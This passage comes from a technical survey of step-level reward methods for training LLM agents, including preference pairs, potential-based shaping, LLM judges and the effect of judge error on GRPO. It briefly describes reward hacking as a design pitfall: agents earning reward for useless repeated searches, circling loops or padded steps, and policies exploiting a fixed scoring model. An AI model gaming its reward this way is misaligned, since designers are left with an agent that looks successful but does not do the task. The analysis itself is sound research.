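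$$r(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_i$$

$R_i$ is the final reward of continuation $i$. The last step needs no sampling because its result is already known. The method keeps a pair only if the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a set amount and the agent's full attempt also ends with a lower reward than the expert's.

The pair contains everything from step $t$ to the end of each attempt, not just the two actions. IPR therefore keeps DPO from penalizing earlier steps, but training can still penalize good actions after the mistake.

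In its best training round, IPR reached an average reward of 69.4 on shopping, database and household tasks, compared with 66.4 for the best round of DPO on whole attempts. On the shopping task, IPR's score fell from 71.3 to 66.4 without the step pairs, but only to 70.2 without the whole-attempt pairs. The order of the step pairs agreed with a hand-built scoring rule up to 82% of the time. Training IPR took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for the whole-attempt method.

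Longer tasks require more continuations. Scoring two actions at each of nine non-final steps takes 90. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses none. At each expert step, the agent proposes four actions, and the method removes any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected one. If none remains, the method skips the step, so usable pairs become rarer as the agent learns to match the expert.

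On the retail tasks of τ-bench, this method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.4%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. Training also involved rewriting each decision in several formats, so the step pairs may not explain the whole gain. The method treats any action not equivalent to the expert's as worse, so it can reject sensible steps taken in a different order.

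Expert attempts also leave out situations that only a weaker agent gets into. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the policy's own failures. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions, then scores them and the original from 0 to 1. If the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the policy continues from that alternative to the end of the task. The method keeps the pair only if the new attempt succeeds.

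Training on pairs from 16% of the steps raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on 103 research questions to 49.5%, a relative gain of 37%.

### Giving important steps more weight

Two complete attempts can also provide step pairs if a designer lines up their steps and gives the important differences more weight. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* for phone agents serving users with different attitudes to privacy. People carried out each of 151 tasks twice, once prioritising privacy and once prioritising convenience. Their method, TIPO, adds "no action" placeholders to the shorter attempt until both are the same length.

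Each pair of steps receives a weight based on the difference $\Delta s_t$ between their preference scores:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta s_t}{\Delta_{\max}},0,1\right)^\gamma$$

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours large differences. With $\gamma = 2$, a difference of 80% of the maximum gets a weight of 0.64, while a 20% difference gets 0.04. TIPO multiplies the term inside each step's DPO loss by this weight, and sets it to zero when the chosen action is a placeholder.

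TIPO raised a measure of compliance with users' preferences from 31.9 under DPO to 46.2, but step success hardly changed (65.3% and 65.6%). Weighting alone gave a compliance score of 38.9, and ignoring the placeholders without weighting gave 35.5. The training weights and the compliance measure both rely on predefined categories of privacy-related behaviour, which may favour TIPO.

Steps that are lined up across two attempts may still come from different situations. If one attempt refuses a permission and the other grants it, the agents may see different screens at the next step. Weights can reduce the influence of a bad comparison, but the two situations still differ.

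### When a better-looking action leads to a worse end

The main objection to step pairs is that the better-looking action may lead to a worse result. Opening the cheapest fare may look efficient, for example, but leave the agent with a ticket that it cannot refund. The methods differ in whether they check for this:

| Method | How it chooses the better action | Does it check the final result? |
|---|---|---|
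| Verma | Pass/fail verdict on each step | No |
| NVIDIA | Designer's scoring function | Only if the scoring function does |
| Zhou and colleagues | Critic trained on final results | Indirectly, without running the candidates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Policy's own comparisons | No |
| Zhai and colleagues | Average reward in tree search | Yes, but sometimes with few runs |
| Xiong and colleagues | Average of five continuations after each action | Yes, for both actions |
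| Chen and Yuille | Always prefers the expert's action | Not for the rejected action |
| Li and colleagues | Model's scores, then a continuation | Yes, for the alternative |
| Lin and colleagues | User's privacy preference | No, because both attempts can complete the task |

Li and colleagues' findings support checking. They also trained an agent on step pairs from the same scoring model without testing the results. Their full method beat this and every other training method they tried by at least five percentage points, but it also used only selected steps from failed attempts, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

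A single successful continuation can be luck. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time whichever action it takes. If it tries five alternatives once each, at least one will succeed 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$), and the method will record a preference for an action that is no better than the original. Running the original action again five times would expose this. IPR's comparison of averages is less prone to this error because it samples continuations after both actions.

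The result also depends on which agent continues from the step. Asking the customer to confirm may look like a mistake if the current agent handles the reply badly, even though a better agent would succeed. Running new continuations after each round of training can correct this error, but it takes more compute.

Checking the final result can even reverse a correct pair if the measure of success ignores a rule, such as the confirmation rule. The airline could use that rule to rank the pair and run continuations only for choices that no rule settles, such as which fare to open first.

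## Turning step scores into rewards for reinforcement learning

DPO uses step pairs, which only rank two actions, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every step. That number can measure the quality of the action, the chance that the attempt will succeed after it, or the action's progress, which is the change in that chance.

Asking the airline's customer for confirmation would score differently on quality, estimated chance of success (which reinforcement learning researchers call a value), and progress. A judge should grade the question's quality highly because the rules require it. If the attempt had a 70% chance of success both before and after the question, the value is 0.7 and the progress is zero.

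### Why values pay for extra steps

Suppose a judge estimates an agent's chance of success at 0.4 when an attempt starts. The estimate rises to 0.6 after the agent opens the list of refundable fares, falls to 0.3 after it clicks on the wrong date, and rises to 0.7 after it goes back and selects the right fare.

If each step earns the new estimate as its reward, the three steps earn 1.6 in total. Repeating a search that changes nothing would then earn another 0.7, and ten such searches would earn 7. Averaging the rewards instead of adding them doesn't remove the problem, because two more useless steps at 0.7 would raise the average from 0.53 to 0.6.

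If each step earns the change in the estimate, the rewards are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. A search that leaves the estimate unchanged now earns nothing. The rewards add up to 0.3, the last estimate minus the first (0.7 − 0.4), because the intermediate estimates cancel.

Without the negative reward, the agent could repeatedly click on the wrong date and go back, earning 0.4 each time. In the 1990s, designers rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it exploited the same loophole by learning to ride in circles.

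Values don't cause this problem when they are used only to rank actions in the same situation. Progress is each action's value minus the same starting estimate, so ranking by progress gives the same order as ranking by value.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that rewarding changes of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds this reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

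$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$, at most one, makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt that visits states $s_0$ to $s_T$, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the attempt has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy does not change.

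In the airline example, suppose a fourth step completes the booking and earns an outcome reward of 1. With no discount, the rewards are:

| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Shaping reward | With outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens refundable fares | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Clicks on the wrong date | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Goes back and selects the fare | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
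| Completes the booking | 0.7 | 0 (end) | −0.7 | +0.3 |

The total is 0.6, or the outcome minus the first estimate. If the booking had failed, the total would have been −0.4.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if the potentials are bounded, the final potential is zero, and the shaping rewards use the same discount as the rest of the return. Without the zero at the end, a failed attempt that still looked promising to the judge would keep its +0.3. A mismatched discount adds a hidden penalty or bonus. For example, shaping with a discount of 0.9 in an otherwise undiscounted task subtracts 0.07 from the agent's reward for every idle step where the estimate stays at 0.7. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, deliberately varies the discount with the length of each segment to control how much the model writes.

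The potential must also stay fixed while the policy trains. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer applies directly if both change together. This limitation matters for agents because an estimate of the chance of success goes out of date as the agent improves.

Wrong potentials can make the best policy easier or harder to find, but they cannot change which policy is best, which is useful when the judge is imperfect. However, this guarantee also preserves any flaw in the outcome reward, such as a database check that misses the unconfirmed charge.

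Ng and colleagues showed that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or lead the agent to delay finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which attempt scores higher.

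### Giving each step its own advantage

Potential-based rewards have no effect if the designer adds them up and gives GRPO one total per attempt. Each total is the outcome minus 0.4, and GRPO removes the 0.4 when it subtracts the group average. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows a related case in which the final potential is not set to zero. There the step rewards add up to the finished response's score, so the credit for individual steps disappears.

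Training therefore needs a separate advantage for each step. One choice is the step's own reward, which is −0.3 for clicking on the wrong date and depends entirely on the judge's estimates. Another is the sum of all rewards from that step onward, which equals the outcome minus the estimate before the step, or 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. This sum depends more on how the attempt ended, so it encourages a mistake that the agent later repaired.

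Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two by multiplying the reward $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the step's own reward, and setting it to 1 uses the whole sum. With no discount and $\lambda = 0.5$, the wrong click gets −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about −0.03.

### Direct judge grades

The most direct source of step rewards is a judge that reads the attempt and grades each step. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses a version of this method as a baseline. The judge gives every turn of a conversation a weight, and the turn's reward is that weight times the outcome reward. If the weights add up to one, extra turns divide the same total reward into smaller parts. But with positive weights, every turn of a successful attempt receives some reward, so B's premature charge would receive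 a smaller reward rather than a penalty. Calling a commercial model throughout training would have cost too much and taken too long, so the experiment used an open judge with 14 billion parameters.

A judge can also grade the quality of each step without considering the outcome. Such grades helped in the SCRIBE experiments on tool use, although grading by subgoal helped more. Quality grades can change which policy is best, which helps when the outcome check doesn't cover a rule. The airline could give 0 for an acceptable step and −1 for one that breaks a rule. The agent then earns nothing for an extra search but loses a point for an unconfirmed charge, even if the booking succeeds.

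### Estimating success from attempts: the two AgentPRM papers

Two papers used the name AgentPRM for models that score an agent's steps. The earlier one, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), estimated the chance of success without a judge. The policy made 10,000 attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. For each action in each situation, the method averaged the discounted final rewards of the attempts that took that action there. Ignoring the discount, an action that led to success in three of four attempts would score 0.75.

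A model with 3 billion parameters learned to predict these averages, so it could also score new actions. The policy then proposed alternative actions in stored situations, the scoring model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on these rankings. Because the scores only ranked actions in the same situation, they did not reward the policy for taking extra steps. A penalty kept the policy close to the previous round's version, whose attempts had been used to train the scoring model.

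Choudhury repeated the whole cycle three times, and success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. When training continued long enough against a single scoring model, success fell while the predicted rewards kept rising. Collecting new attempts and retraining the scoring model allowed the next round to improve again.

The scores could still be noisy. In a separate run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from about 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury stabilised training by mixing in information from a reference policy $\mu$ that succeeded 65% of the time:

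$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\big(r(s,a) + \gamma V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)\big)$$

$Q^\pi$ is the estimated value of the action under the current policy, $r$ is the task reward for the step, and $V^\mu$ is the reference policy's expected reward from a given state. The part multiplied by $\alpha$ is the task reward plus a shaping reward with $V^\mu$ as the potential. With $\alpha = 0.5$, success rose steadily to 82%. $V^\mu$ was estimated from 70,000 attempts, so the improvement required much more data as well as a different formula. The method ranks single actions by the mixture instead of summing it over an attempt, so the guarantee from potential-based shaping does not apply.

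When no reliable measure of success exists, expert attempts can take its place. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, trains the scoring model to distinguish an expert's steps from the policy's. The model again learns from differences between consecutive values, here each action's score and the discounted score of the next. With 10,000 expert attempts, success reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% from fine-tuning on the same attempts.

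In the later paper, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained a model to predict both the chance of success, which they call promise, and progress. If $M_t$ is the model's score for step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ is the training label, the loss for that step is

$$\tfrac12\big(M_t-\hat Q_t\big)^2 + \big[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

The first term penalises wrong values, and the second penalises wrong changes between steps. Suppose the labels for two steps are 0.4 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 are both too high by 0.1, but the change is right, so the second term is zero. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 are also each off by 0.1, but they stay flat while the labels rise by 0.2, so the second term adds 0.04 to the loss.

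Xi and colleagues used GAE to calculate the labels from the model's current predictions and the final result of each attempt, instead of running many continuations from every step. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, labels from continuations took 1.9 times as many tokens and produced a weaker model.

The main test used the model to guide a search. At each step, the search kept the eight most promising partial attempts and tried eight next actions for each. A 3-billion-parameter agent completed 76.0% of WebShop tasks this way, compared with 54.5% when a model trained only on values guided the search. The difference was 12.4 percentage points on a crafting game and less than one point on a grid-world task. Removing the progress term from the loss lowered performance.

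Xi and colleagues also report more stable reinforcement learning with AgentPRM than with other reward models. That experiment used only the score of the final step, as a single reward for the whole attempt. It shows that AgentPRM can grade finished attempts, but it doesn't test step rewards in training.

Using the change between two scores to measure an action's merit also assumes that the environment responds predictably. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success when the agent asks a question. The chance rises to 80% if the customer gives a clear answer and falls to 40% if the answer is vague. The agent then receives +0.2 or −0.2 for the same question, depending on the answer. This luck averages out over many attempts, but it adds noise to each one.

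### Learning step rewards from ranked attempts: iStar

A grader that can only rank whole attempts can still provide step rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, introduced iStar, which trains a second language model alongside the policy. The policy makes a group of attempts, an outcome check or judge sorts them into better and worse ones, and the second model learns from the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. The reward for action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$ is

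$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the latest saved version of the policy. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the second model gives a request for confirmation twice the probability that the policy gives it. The request earns 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. A premature charge with half the probability earns −0.07. Like the critic in SWEET-RL, the model needs many attempts to separate useful steps from those that merely accompany success.

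iStar calculates two advantages and adds them:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} + \alpha\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

$R_i$ is the outcome reward of attempt $i$, standardised across the group. The step rewards $r_{i,t}$ are standardised across all steps of all attempts in the group, and $\alpha$ sets their influence.

Under the plain weighted sum, attempt B had an advantage of +0.38 despite its unconfirmed charge. Suppose its flight search has a step advantage of +0.8 and the charge has −2.0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the search gets a combined advantage of +0.78 and the charge gets −0.62, so training encourages the search and discourages the charge. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the charge still gets +0.18. Its combined advantage becomes negative only when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.19, so a designer should check the combined advantages of known violations.

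On WebShop, iStar raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5% when added to RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. These are averages over three training runs. GiGPO, which groups steps by matching situations, reached 84.1% on WebShop and 85.9% on VisualSokoban.

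The gains were small on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations where a language model grades goal completion from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are increases of about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and 48% that Liu and colleagues report.

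They also compared several ways of using step rewards, with one training run for each:

| Step rewards | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Penalties built into the puzzle | – | 87.5% |
| iStar rewards added to the outcome before calculating advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| iStar rewards calculated for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar rewards standardised separately, then added | 89.1% | 93.0% |

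Adding advantages did better than merging rewards in both tasks. One plausible reason is the scale problem described earlier for weighted sums of dimensions. Rewarding each token also did worse than rewarding each step, which the researchers attribute to noise. Separate standardisation does not make the step rewards safe in Ng and colleagues' sense, because the sum of the two advantages is not a potential difference.

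### Reading step scores from existing models

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a new model. They compare an agent that has already gone through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself. Under the same penalty for drifting from the reference model that DPO assumes, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. Solving for the exponent gives

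$$Q(s,a)-V(s) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V$ is the value of the state before acting. Their difference, which Oh and colleagues call progress advantage, measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The result holds even when tools or customers respond unpredictably, but it requires the trained policy to be exactly optimal for its reward, which outsiders can rarely check for a released model.

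The researchers generated eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks and used the scores to pick one. For a 9-billion-parameter model, average success rose from 54.7% for a typical attempt to 62.1%, while perfect selection would have given 67.5%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 33.1% to 38.8%, while perfect selection would have given 45.4%. The researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates these figures, but one fixed method still beat the alternatives they tested.

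Progress advantage was less consistent at predicting whether an attempt had succeeded. It did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of four agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, but Claude did better for three of four on the retail tasks, often by a wide margin. The choice of earlier version also matters. In a puzzle where the researchers had the exact starting model, choosing attempts by score picked a successful one every time. With a related model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

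Oh and colleagues did not use these scores as training rewards. Doing so would probably reinforce whatever the earlier training had taught. If that training rewarded quick bookings regardless of confirmation, an unconfirmed charge could get a high score.

*Grad2Reward* extracts finer rewards from a judge's verdict on a whole response. It measures how strongly each token contributed to that verdict, using the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model). If $g_t$ is the gradient for token $t$ and $e_t$ is its embedding, the token's reward is

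$$r_t = r\,\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}},\qquad b_t = g_t\cdot e_t$$

where $r$ is the reward for the whole response and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are. With contributions of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $\tau = 1$, four tokens receive 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the reward. Even the token that counted against the verdict receives a positive share.

The method calculates shares only for criteria that the judge marks as true. If the airline's criterion were "the customer confirmed first", B would fail it and no token would receive blame. A negatively weighted criterion that describes the fault, "charged the card without confirmation", would penalize the tokens that led the judge to its verdict.

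For each token, *Grad2Reward* then sums the rewards from that token to the end of the response. In the example, these sums are 1, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.03. The sums fall towards the end however good the text is. The method standardises them against all tokens in the group, so the last words of even an excellent response can get a negative advantage.

Despite this, the method improved training on open-ended questions. On HealthBench, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 44.5, compared with 39.5 when trained using GRPO with whole-response rewards. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 51.1 and 47.8. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the smaller model's score only to 45.9. The method needs access to the judge's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely provide, and the experiments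 did not include agents.

### When every attempt fails

Ordinary GRPO cannot learn from a group in which every attempt earns zero. Step rewards made by dividing the outcome among the steps do not help, because each step also gets zero. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) gives failed attempts partial credit when their code resembles that of successful ones, but this works only if at least one attempt in the group succeeds. iStar can score the steps even when every attempt fails, using what its second model learned from other tasks, but the update then depends entirely on that model.

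*SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, gives a reward of 0.1 for each successful tool call and −0.1 for each failed one. In its example, four failed attempts earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Their GRPO advantages would be +1.18, −1.52, +0.51 and −0.17, so training favours the attempt with the most successful calls. But a successful call may not be useful. If completing the task earned 1, ten needless lookups would earn about as much.

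Another option is to make the task easier to start. When Choudhury drew half of the training situations from an expert's attempts and kept the same scoring model, the success rate after the first round was 82% instead of 73.9%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor grade a failed answer by how far it got before going wrong. Their judge gives a probability $q_k$ that the first error is in step $k$, and a probability $q_0$ that there is no error. For an answer with $n$ steps, progress is the expected share of steps before the first error:

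$$\mathrm{progress} = q_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

The reward combines this with the judge's calibrated probability $r_{\mathrm{out}}$ that the final answer is correct:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{out}} + (1-r_{\mathrm{out}})\times 0.5\times\mathrm{progress}$$

Suppose an answer has four steps. The judge gives a probability of 0.1 to no error, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0 to a first error in steps 1 to 4. Progress is

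$$0.1 + 0.1\times 0 + 0.2\times\tfrac14 + 0.6\times\tfrac24 + 0\times\tfrac34 = 0.45$$

If $r_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.30. Another failed answer with the same $r_{\mathrm{out}}$ but progress of 0.2 would get 0.19, so GRPO could now give the first answer a higher advantage. Each answer still gets one reward as a whole rather than one for each step.

The judge found real errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed answers to mathematics problems and had the policy continue from just before the step the judge flagged and from just after it. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. When the step was chosen at random, the rates were almost the same, at 9.1% from before it and 9.7% from after it.

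In the experiment on hard problems described earlier, training with the judge alone led to 74.1% on MATH500, and training with the answer key led to 75.3%. The judge's reward only weakly separated correct answers, which averaged 0.73, from wrong ones, which averaged 0.41. A third reward gave 1 to answers that matched the key and half of the progress score to the rest. This provided a training signal even in groups with no correct answer, where the answer key alone gave none. These made up between 42% and 51% of the training groups. The policy trained with this combined reward scored 75.7%, but its lead over the answer key alone could easily be due to chance.

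The progress formula can also reward padding. If the first error is in step 3 of 4, progress is 0.5. Adding four correct but unnecessary steps before the error moves it to step 7 of 8 and raises progress to 0.75. The experiment showed no visible sign of this, and longer answers tended to receive less partial credit.

The position of the first error is a less reliable guide for agents than it is in mathematics, where one wrong step usually spoils everything after it. Xi and colleagues observe that a web agent can go back after clicking on the wrong page. An attempt with a harmless early misclick could get almost no credit, while one in which the agent charged the card without permission at the tenth and last step would get a progress score of 0.9. The airline would need to ask for the first error that the agent did not repair, and to penalise serious violations separately.

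### Offline pairs or online rewards

The designer must also choose between offline pairs, which the judge grades once before training, and online rewards, for which it grades attempts throughout training. For offline pairs, grading four ten-step attempts at each of 1,000 tasks takes 40,000 step judgements, and the airline can reuse the grades while it tries different margins or DPO settings. Online rewards would take 120,000 step judgements over three passes through the same tasks.

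The source of the rewards changes the cost considerably. For one group of four ten-step attempts, the numbers of judge calls are:

| Reward | Judge calls | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per attempt | 4 | None |
| One grade per step | 40 | None |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's outcome and first-error questions, each in two orders | 16 | None |
| *Grad2Reward* with three criteria | 12 | A gradient calculation for each criterion met |
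| iStar with a judge for outcomes | 4 | Training and running a second model |

These calls can take much of the training time. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, the judge scored 256 answers in two orders at every training step, or 51,200 readings over 100 steps. Scoring took 146 of each step's 340 seconds, even though the judge wrote no critique. On the hard problems, a training step took about 4 minutes with the answer key, 8 minutes when the judge also graded failed answers, and 13.5 minutes when the judge replaced the key.

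Offline pairs also limit exposure to the judge's mistakes. A wrong pair can still teach the policy something bad, but the policy cannot produce new attempts for the judge to misjudge. But the pairs only show the old policy's behavior. If training stops the agent from making charges without confirmation but leads it to ask for confirmation twice, a fixed dataset may contain no example of the new fault.

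Online rewards can correct the new fault if the judge detects it. But as the policy changes, the judge's error rates can shift and estimates of the chance of success can become outdated, so the designer has to keep checking both against new attempts.

Choudhury keeps the scoring model fixed while the policy trains, then updates the scoring model on new attempts before the next round. Between rounds, the designer can test it against fresh expert labels. iStar updates its second model at every training step, so its step rewards follow the policy more closely, but any bias in the judge that ranks the attempts affects each update before anyone can check for it.

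The airline could start with offline preference pairs, where staff can check how the judge treats confirmation. Online training makes more sense once a program can verify the confirmation rule from the booking log, leaving the judge to grade qualities where a mistake does less harm.

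## How much judge error training can tolerate

Suppose tests show that the airline's judge accepts 30% of bad bookings and rejects 10% of good ones. Training may still work, because each update draws on many attempts and some of the errors cancel out. How well they cancel depends on what causes them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad, and systematic if the probability also depends on the task or on what the output contains. For example, a judge's errors are random if it misses one unconfirmed charge in ten by chance, but systematic if it misses every unconfirmed charge followed by a polite closing message.

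### The advantage gap under random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO when the reward is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. On average, a good attempt earns one minus the false-negative rate (FNR), and a bad attempt earns the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two averages is called Youden's index:

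$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality has a $J$ of 0, and one that accepts bad attempts more often than good ones has a negative $J$.

If a large group's rewards have mean $q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected GRPO advantages of good and bad attempts differ by

$$\frac{(1-\mathrm{FNR}) - q}{\sigma} - \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

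Because every reward is 0 or 1, $q$ is also the share of attempts that the judge accepts, and $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

Suppose half of the airline agent's bookings are bad, and the judge accepts 90% of the good bookings and 30% of the bad ones. Then $q$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.49 and $J$ is 0.6, so the gap is 0.6/0.49, or about 1.22. A perfect judge would accept half of the bookings, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a gap of 2. The errors therefore remove about 39% of the signal. In groups of four, the gap is 0.97 with this judge and 1.62 with a perfect one, partly because some groups receive four identical rewards, but the proportion lost is about the same.

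The same judge does more damage on hard tasks. If nine bookings in ten are bad, the gap is 1.25, more than 60% below the 3.33 that a perfect judge would give.

To get from this gap to a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as choosing between a good and a bad attempt, with probability $p$ of the bad one. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

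$J$ is the only factor on the right-hand side that can change sign, so its sign determines the direction of change. When $J$ is positive, bad attempts become rarer. When it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when it is negative, bad attempts take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ stays positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

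The conclusion assumes binary rewards, random errors, a policy that sometimes produces a good attempt, and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Many GRPO setups include such a penalty, and the policy then settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. A noisier judge weakens the effect of the rewards, so the final policy is worse however long training lasts. The penalty also limits the harm from a judge with a negative $J$.

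Similar reasoning applies to graded scores if the judge's noise leaves their averages unchanged. In the airline example, noise raised the variance of the weighted totals from 0.47 to 0.72, which raised the standard deviation from 0.69 to 0.85. In a large group, this shrinks the expected gap between any two advantages by about 19%.

### Random flips in experiments

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Unit tests checked each program, and the researchers flipped the results at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 updates, it had these success rates, averaged over five runs:

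| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning almost stopped when $J$ was zero and reversed when it was negative, as the theory predicts. However, the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show that they eventually would. With a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a worse agent.

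In the two runs with a $J$ of 0.3, the strict judge, which rejected 70% of correct programs, trained a better policy than the lenient one, which accepted 70% of wrong programs. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their analysis of late training, but that analysis favours the lenient judge. In it, mistakes disappear faster if the judge has no false negatives.

The gap formula explains this better. When most programs are wrong, false positives reward some of them and raise the standard deviation, while false negatives leave most rewards at zero. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, the gap would be 1.56 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, the gaps are closer, at 0.75 and 0.60, because the strict judge often rejects the whole group. The same reasoning applies to an agent that fails most of its attempts, which is an argument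 for a strict judge early in training.

Errors can also affect several attempts at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped test results either for a whole group of attempts or within individual attempts. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to a share $\varepsilon$ of the groups, the average advantage is $1-2\varepsilon$ times its error-free value, and the relative differences between attempts are preserved.

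Whole-group flips did little harm. The validation score was 0.890 without noise, and it fell by less than 0.01 at flip rates up to 20% and by 0.02 at 30%. The losses could be larger, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. Flipping individual attempts lowered scores more. At a 10% rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to between 0.854 and 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips. A judge that reads attempts one at a time is more likely to make individual mistakes, so the whole-group results are a poor guide to how its errors would affect training.

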